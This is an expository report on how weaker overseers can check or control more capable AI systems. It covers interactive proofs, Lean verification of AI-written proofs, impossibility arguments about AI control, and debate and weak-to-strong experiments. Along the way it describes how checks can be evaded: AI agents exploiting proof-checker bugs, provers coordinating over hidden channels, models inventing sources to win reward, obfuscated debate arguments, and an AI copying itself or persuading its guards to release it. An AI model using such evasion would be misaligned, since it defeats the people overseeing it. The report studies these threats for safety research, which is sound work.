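The provers must not communicate during the questioning. If the second prover knew which border the first had to describe, it could always give a matching answer, and two provers would be no easier to catch than one. They may still agree on a strategy beforehand, so even two copies of the same program could serve. In the two-group game, the ruler kept control because the citizens failed to coordinate, and the verifier likewise relies on the stronger side's inability to coordinate. AI debate, in which two AI models argue before a human judge, draws on this theory. But the theorem assumes the provers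 are separated, and it may be hard to isolate two systems that are better at finding hidden channels than the people who built the barrier.

### Delegated computation

Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited power, and even an honest prover may need it. No real machine could act as the prover for a large game of Hex. In practice, people more often want to check work that a real computer can do but a smaller one cannot. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, describes this as a weak device delegating a computation to a stronger one.

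Checking the product of two tables of numbers can take far less work than computing it. Multiplying two tables, A and B, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. If a server returns C as the answer, a client can choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. Repeating the check 20 times with a new random list each time reduces the chance of missing an error to below one in a million and takes about 60 million multiplications.

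Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, extended this kind of saving to a broad class of computations. Their prover is an ordinary computer, so they called their results "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in Harry Potter. They treat a computation as layers of simple operations, with each layer using the results of the one below. The prover states the final result, and a version of sum-check reduces this claim to one about the layer below. This repeats until the only remaining claim is about the original input, which the verifier already has.

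The verifier's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on the number of layers in the computation. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues therefore saves the verifier a lot of work when the computation can be split into many parts that run in parallel, but little when each step depends on the one before, because a long chain of such steps has many layers.

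Commercial systems, such as those that certify batches of cryptocurrency transactions, usually leave out the conversation between verifier and prover. Instead, the prover generates its own questions by putting its messages through a hash function, a formula whose output is hard to predict. This is convenient but weakens the guarantee, because a prover with unlimited computing power could try one false message after another until the formula produced favourable questions. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a practical attack on a version of the protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues. They designed a computation that included the hash function itself, which allowed it to produce the questions in advance. Systems of this kind are safe only if the prover cannot do certain calculations, and that assumption becomes less secure as provers improve.

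### Code that comes with a proof

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied a similar division of labour to software. Computers often have to run programs from strangers, and inspecting a program can miss harmful code. With proof-carrying code, the computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. A small checker on the owner's computer checks the proof against the program and blocks the program if any step fails.

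The supplier must find the proof, which may be difficult. The owner does not need to know who wrote the program or what they intended. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the checker rejects it because the proof no longer fits, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages a computer should accept. The proof establishes only that a filter obeys the memory policy, so the filter could still discard every message from the owner's bank. This is another specification gap, which the owner could close only by adding a rule about which messages to accept.

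### Lean and the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians now use the same approach for their own theorems. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. A Lean proof divides an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A relatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step, so it doesn't need to ask random questions. The check doesn't depend on why a step is useful.

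Writing such proofs used to be very slow. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and a large team then spent more than a decade writing a formal proof with older proof assistants, and finished in 2014. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that AI companies now publish formal proofs at the same time as the ordinary ones.

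Cook was writing about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took roughly 88 hours to prove that it can, under a smooth outside force. The company's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

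The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, while working on the problem. A person reading day and night at an ordinary speed would need more than 700 years to read them all. Lean checked only the finished proof and did not have to examine the agents' other output or assess whether their methods were sensible. Scientific American wrote that this check "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

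The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026 is a similar case. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method takes time exponential in n in the worst case, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than exponential growth. OpenAI again published a proof in Lean.

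In both cases, a program with no understanding of fluids or algorithms certified work that few specialists could have checked quickly. The AI systems had far more knowledge and skill than the program, but it could still check their work because a proof is much easier to check than to find, and because the kernel applies the same rules however capable the author is.

### Stating the right theorem

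A proof checker tests very reliably whether a proof establishes a formal statement, so most of the remaining risk is that the statement does not match what its author meant. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two other such cubes, and the same for higher powers. If someone writes the theorem in Lean but forgets to require that the numbers be positive, an AI could "disprove" the faulty version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof. An impossible condition is just as bad, because it makes a statement true whatever its conclusion. Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, for instance, because there are no such numbers.

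A reader of Computational Complexity commented that one wrong definition can make an entire formal result worthless, whereas a mistake in ordinary code may cause only a tolerable bug. This is a danger when AI also writes the definitions. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can inspect it closely. The Clay Institute also published its official version of the Navier–Stokes problem 26 years before OpenAI's agents started work, which made it hard to adjust the question to fit the answer.

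In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider (2026) found that the formal statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) correctly expresses the intended result, although with a somewhat weaker bound than the written paper. He also calculated that the version of the new method that achieves the paper's main bound differs from trying every possibility only for problems with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The theorem is important because it removes the basis for many claims that other problems are hard. But someone who wanted a faster way to solve 3-SAT would gain nothing from it, even though the statement is true and Lean checked it.

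A specification gap can also exist between a formal proof and the written paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the wrong factorization gives −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

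Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. Another bound differs in both result and argument. An AI translating a proof keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed by using a different argument.

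Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. The difference between the two proofs matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, since Lean may never have checked that lemma, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. They also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation in general, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical language is at least as hard as problems that no program can solve.

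### Trusting the checker

An error in the kernel could let a false proof through. Readers of Computational Complexity discussed this risk after the Navier–Stokes announcement. One reader had heard from better-informed people that bugs in Lean are so rare that they seem to appear only in examples designed to find them, and that a misstated theorem was a more likely problem. Another replied that a large group of AI agents might well find such a bug and exploit it.

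The second reader's concern also limits the comparison with cancer. A tumour gets past the body's checks through random mutations, while an intelligent system can search for weaknesses in the checks on it. Decades of honest use of a verifier would reveal few of the bugs that only a dishonest prover would trigger.

A Lean file can run its own programs while Lean processes it, and such a program can add a theorem to the list of accepted results without proving it. The tool lean4checker guards against this by sending every theorem through the kernel again. Separate kernels, such as nanoda, can also recheck a proof, and a false proof would have to exploit an error in each kernel to pass them all. People can inspect a checker of a few thousand lines far more thoroughly than they can inspect the AI system that wrote the proof, and they can run the checker on a computer that the system cannot reach.

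Proofs about software also assume that their model of the machine is accurate. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. To save time, these processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that makes the processor read secret data the program should never access, and can then infer the data from tiny differences in timing. A correct proof that the program never reads that data would not have prevented the attack, because the usual models left out the guessing.

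### Proof without understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on Tao's website (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call this "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, and mathematicians spent years simplifying the solution and teaching it to students. The medallists fear that AI will produce true statements faster than people can absorb the ideas behind them.

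In this report's terms, they describe a specification gap that had done little harm until a more capable system appeared. People could rarely solve a great problem without understanding it, but AI separates solving from understanding, much as contraception separated sex from reproduction.

Not all mathematicians agree that this is a loss. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He thinks that verified machine proofs add to what mathematicians can use. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but argues that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for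 the number of papers they produce, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them.

Nguyen's reply is convincing where people need only the answer. An engineer can use a verified formula safely without knowing how anyone proved it. But people still have to judge whether a formal statement expresses what they mean, which is the one task they cannot delegate to Lean. That skill comes largely from understanding earlier proofs, so overseers who stopped trying to understand proofs might gradually become worse at it.

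### What the verifier controls

Interactive proofs meet the four conditions for a solution better than any of the biological or political cases. The prover exceeds the verifier in every kind of reasoning. A single-prover protocol needs no strong allies, the guarantee holds however much more capable the prover becomes, and the verifier can make the risk of error as small as needed by asking more questions. But the guarantee only limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim.

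Most of what people want from a powerful system has not been stated precisely enough for a verifier to check. Hospital patients should be treated kindly, for example, but nobody has written a formal definition of kindness that a checker could apply. Engineers can prove that a car's software will brake whenever its sensors report an obstacle within a certain distance, but they have no similar proof that the sensors will recognise a child in a Halloween costume. People can often state narrower properties, such as limits on which files a program may open, and proofs of these are valuable. Someone still has to decide whether these properties would together keep a system safe.

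A verifier also has no power over what the prover does between questions. Being able to reject false proofs does not let it make the prover reveal a true one. A prover that discovered how to break a widely used code could say nothing and start reading other people's messages.

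## Impossibility proofs and what they leave possible

An overseer who wants to restrain a system, and not only check its answers, would do better with a test that could examine the system's program before anyone ran it and determine whether it could ever do harm. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no such test can work for every program, and some researchers have concluded that people therefore cannot fully control advanced AI.

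### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. A few lines of code could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if they found one. Running the program for any length of time could not show that it never stops, because it might still stop later. We know that it runs forever only because mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

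In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, we could write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the checker answers yes and stops if it answers no. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case.

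Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that any question about what programs compute is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for every program. For example, no method can tell in every case whether two programs always give the same output. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, and a simple search can still check whether a program contains the word "delete".

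### A program that does harm only if it stops

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to safety. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. The paper describes a program that runs a computation sealed off from the world, then carries out a harmful act, which it reaches only if the computation stops. The checker's verdict on this program would reveal whether the computation stops, and the same method would work for any computation. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this for every computation, so the checker cannot exist.

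A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and launches a missile only if it finds one, is safe because no counterexample exists. But a checker could certify that the program is safe only by proving the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. They assume that such a machine must be able to run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. A guarantee of its safety would then have to cover all programs, which is impossible. They accept that approximate tests might still work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

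This concession matters because the standard for a solution set out at the start requires only that failures be rare. A test that wrongly approved one dangerous system in a billion might meet it. However, as with bugs in a proof checker, a capable system could search for the programs the test gets wrong.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity, objects that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous", then finishes, is plainly safe. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It also accepts that the unintended consequences of complex programs are a serious source of risk.

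Undecidability also does not depend on a capability gap. Contrary is only a few lines long, and a superintelligent checker would fail on it just as a simple one would. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of their paper, gives examples of tiny programs that are hard to predict. The examples are Turing machines, simple model computers that write symbols on a tape according to a short list of rules. One with only five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A professor of computer science therefore could not reliably check every program that a ten-year-old might write.

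Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the question is decidable for them. A large enough checker could detect a loop by watching for the computer to return to an earlier state. But a million bits of memory, far less than a phone has, allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different states.

People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, as the 2016 version points out. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, because systems that learn are harder to predict. That worry is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

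### Many different AI systems

Hector Zenil of King's College London and three colleagues argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026) that misalignment is mathematically inevitable in sufficiently general AI, so people should manage it instead of trying to eliminate it. They think people should respond to undecidability by having many AI systems with different goals keep one another in check.

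The *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* proves that no method can always tell whether an AI agent's answers will settle down. It describes an agent that simulates some computation. The agent's answers settle if the computation stops and keep changing otherwise. A method that could always tell whether an agent's answers would settle could therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

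The reduction works, but settling down is not the same as alignment, since an agent could settle on harmful answers or keep varying harmless ones forever. The lack of a universal test also does not make misalignment inevitable, because an agent can be aligned even if no method could confirm alignment for every agent. In the experiments, each reply had a limit of 512 tokens and each debate ended after at most 50 comments or 45 minutes, so every agent was certain to stop.

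Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten debates on questions such as euthanasia and the exploitation of nature. They held each debate once among commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and once among open models, which anyone can download. A human expert tried to provoke the commercial models with arguments against human-centred values. Two of the open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to be subversive. The researchers used an index that combined the meaning, complexity and emotional tone of each comment to detect changes of opinion.

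Across 1,029 comments, the commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models often did and expressed a wider range of views. A longer version of the study, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), reports that two of the open models frequently agreed with the subversive ones.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience, because a group that disagrees is less likely to converge on one harmful view. They advise against using a central system to coordinate the others, because nobody could fully control that system either. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the commercial models' rigidity would also make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong.

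The experiments did not test that claim, because no debate began with a harmful model that the others tried to correct. A model whose opinions change easily may be as easy to make harmful as it is to correct. The agents could only exchange comments, so none of them could physically stop another. The comparison between commercial and open models is also uneven, because the commercial models faced one human provocateur and the open models faced two AI provocateurs.

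The supplement also argues that if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the chance of all of them becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of ten agents independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. More agents therefore make people safer only if the harmless ones can stop the harmful ones. As with the body's defences against cancer, the calculation depends on independence, which is doubtful for models trained on much the same text.

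### Yampolskiy's case against control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. He places the burden of argument on those who expect to control it, whereas Hanson placed it on those who expect AI to be unusually dangerous. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and Yampolskiy says nobody has shown that AI control is solvable.

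Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people to face it eventually. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. He thinks research can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety is not enough when the danger is human extinction. He also thinks having several superintelligent systems would make the problem harder, whereas Zenil and his colleagues recommend having several.

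He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even on a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over somewhere safe. Under aligned control, it works out what the passenger probably wants, such as a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it decides what would be best for the passenger and might stop at a gym without waiting for an order. A car that takes orders literally is dangerous, but the more it relies on its own judgement, the less the passenger controls it.

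Yampolskiy offers a short proof that no machine can obey every order literally. It cannot obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. In practice, an owner would lose nothing by never giving that order. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), itself describes the proof of uncontrollability as not fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

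In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five groups by cause. One group, which includes Rice's theorem, concerns the limits of deduction, and they conclude that these limits rule out complete guarantees of security. Another concerns trade-offs and includes Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They also find that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions.

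Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof shows at most that control is unproven. He quotes Yudkowsky, who points out in reply that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, and that one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy's demand for perfect safety is more convincing, because even a tiny constant risk eventually adds up. But people could be safe in the long run without perfect control if the risk fell fast enough. If it were one in a thousand this year and fell by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time would be no more than one percent.

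### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ross Ashby's law, which the survey also includes, does depend on how the overseer compares with the system. It says that a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. For example, a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at a fixed temperature. The weather alone would leave it 20 degrees too cold, 10 degrees too cold, just right or 10 degrees too warm. The gardener can use a cooler, do nothing, or set a heater to low or high. The table shows how far the temperature would then be from the target:

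| Effect of the weather | Cooler (−10) | Nothing (0) | Low heat (+10) | High heat (+20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |

Each column contains only one zero, so each response is right for only one kind of weather. A gardener who can only do nothing or use low heat reaches the target in two of the four cases, and would need the other two responses as well to reach it every time. More generally, if there are D disturbances and R responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

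The gardener could instead insulate the greenhouse so that the weather never makes it too warm or more than 10 degrees too cold. The gardener would then need only two responses, doing nothing and using low heat, but thick insulation may also block light that the plants need. Overseers of AI can make a similar trade-off. Alfonseca and colleagues mention proposals to seal an AI off completely, which would make it useless, or to let it answer only yes or no. A 100-character message, at eight bits per character, can take about 10²⁴⁰ forms, whereas a yes-or-no answer can take two. The restriction works only if people also limit the number of questions, because 800 yes-or-no answers can convey as much as the message.

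The other approach is to make the controller more capable, for instance with monitoring software or other AI models. Researchers have begun to measure how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones. But if these tools are as capable as the system, someone has to control them too.

Ashby's law does not require an overseer to match a system in every ability. A locked door stops everyone who needs to go through it, however different their plans. An off switch likewise stops many kinds of misbehaviour. A more capable system is harder to control if it can find plans that the switch does not affect, such as copying itself to another computer. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof of the law assumes perfect information and infinite speed, so the law gives only the minimum a controller needs.

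### Systems built to allow a proof

A checker can be reliable despite Rice's theorem if it can return "unknown" for some programs. It approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, so it never approves a harmful program but may reject safe ones, such as the program that launches a missile if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Proof-carrying code works this way, so programmers have to write programs that the checker can approve.

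Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend designing AI on the same principle. Engineers who start with components proven to have a property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, can build an unlimited number of systems with that property. Melo and colleagues particularly want systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. In principle, someone could check such a network by trying every possible input, but there are about 10²⁴⁰ inputs of 100 characters.

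A less demanding option is to filter the outputs. A separate program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then produces only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the network does. Filtering takes extra computing time, and the default answers are often useless. The judge is also hard to write, because it has to express what people want. If the output is itself a program, Rice's theorem applies again, and the judge has to reject any program it cannot prove safe.

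The filter's guarantee covers one output at a time. But an AI agent runs a model in a loop, where each output affects the next input. The loop may never end, and a series of acceptable outputs can still do harm, as when someone empties a bank account through many small payments. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps so that the agent always stops. They acknowledge that this makes alignment possible to check but does not produce it.

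Making a system stop takes little effort. Companies already limit the length of a model's output, and a limited run can still be long enough to solve a hard problem. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Proving what a system will do before it stops takes much more effort. In 2009, Australian researchers finished proving that the seL4 operating system kernel matched its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. AI can now write formal proofs much faster, but it still needs a precise statement to prove.

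Alfonseca and colleagues argue that machines able to help with epidemics or poverty would be too general for formal verification. Current AI gives their argument some support, since no general-purpose system is built so that people can prove it safe. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved several safety properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, but each network had only about 300 units. Large language models have billions of adjustable connections, and nobody has proved that one will never help a user build a weapon. Many AI agents also write and run their own programs, which CSER suggested designers could prevent.

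Engineers can more easily prove things about the computer an AI system runs on than about the AI system itself. The proofs about the seL4 kernel, for example, show that a program confined to one part of memory cannot alter another part, however capable the program is, provided the hardware behaves as the proofs assume. These proofs do not cover the people who read the system's output. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers who intended to keep it confined, and persuaded two of them to let it out.

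## Experiments with weaker overseers of stronger AI models

Developers have no proofs of how a large AI model will behave, so they rely largely on rating its work. MIRI expects this to stop working once people can no longer follow that work. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot judge unaided.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists three problems with rating such work: experts may disagree about the right answer, their time may be too expensive, and they may make systematic mistakes. Anthropic considers the last problem the hardest, because a capable model can learn to exploit such mistakes. A model still gets the most reward by being right if the rater marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, but if the rater always approves of answers that cite a source, the model can get more reward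 by inventing sources.

These methods are hard to test because they are meant for systems more capable than any person, and nobody would know the right answers for much of such a system's work. Researchers therefore build smaller versions of the problem, in which a weak model or a person without expertise oversees a stronger model's work. The researchers know the right answers but hide them from the overseer, so they can count the overseer's mistakes.

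### A small model teaches a larger one

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used small models in place of human raters. They first trained a small model on correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained a much larger model on those labels to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better than the small model. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

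They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the share is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that copied all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, would have a share of zero.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. Results varied greatly by task:

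| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even for very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training two models of intermediate size in between |
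| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

Burns and colleagues think students can outdo their teachers because a large model has already learned a lot about these tasks in its original training, so the labels mainly have to show which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the gap between student and teacher was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the mistakes too.

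Of the three tasks, predicting people's preferences is the most similar to how companies align chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that without better methods, training on human ratings may work poorly for superhuman models.

They also gave two reasons why even these results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. The large models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included good answers to similar questions. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human writing, so it may be harder to draw out.

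The 2025 theoretical paper *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and overtraining on its labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the term "near-lossless" for a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher, so the 2023 figures may understate what is now possible.

### Two models argue before a judge

Weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a student that improves on its overseer's judgement, without changing that judgement. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to help the overseer judge better. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

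The theory behind these experiments resembles that of interactive proofs. Suppose two models disagree about whether the first player can force a win from a certain position in Hex. The model that answered yes makes a move, the other makes the best reply it can find, and they continue until the game ends. The judge only has to see who won. If the first player can force a win, the model that answered yes can counter every reply. Otherwise, its opponent can always stop it.

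If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging their debate. A judge who hears only one side can settle the problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript.

In a simple experiment, Irving and colleagues also had a program recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

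### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2018 theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described a problem that arises when their computing power is limited. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot find the mistake, even while knowing there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

For example, a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false but not which one. If only one is false and the opponent picks at random,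 the judge will see it attack a true claim 999 times in a thousand. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but most disputes have no such test.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the mistake. The prover must then choose an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. If the prover can't locate the factor either, it can't pick out a bad estimate.

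This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number is not stable. If all thousand claims are certain, the number is prime, but if each is only 99.9 percent likely, one is false on average. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways, which makes the estimator's strategy harder to learn through training.

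Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a simpler debate for the same class of problems. The first debater divides its claim into smaller ones. The second debater either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims to dispute.

Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most of 90 published studies are correct and support it, and the first debater says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 do, so the first debater has misdescribed at least 15 of the 60. If the second debater picks one of the 60 at random, the chance of finding a misdescribed study is at least one in four. If the first debater had instead said that exactly 50 of 99 studies supported the claim, a single misdescribed study would be enough to overturn it, and the second debater might have to check all 50 to find it. The second debater could object that this argument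 is too sensitive to a single error.

The chance of reaching a false claim falls with each level of argument. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, it is 1 in 64. Running the debate 300 times would reduce the chance of missing the false claim to less than 1%. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking them all across three levels would mean examining almost a million.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgements as a black box, using only the answers and not how people reach them.

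All these theorems assume that the judge answers the simplest questions correctly. If people systematically get some of those questions wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the ones they get wrong.

### People and models as judges

In the largest recent experiment with human judges, debate helped them modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Some judges read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Others questioned a single model assigned to defend one of the statements. Their accuracy changed from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference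 that could easily be chance.

Even after a debate, people were wrong more than two times in five, compared with one in two for guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

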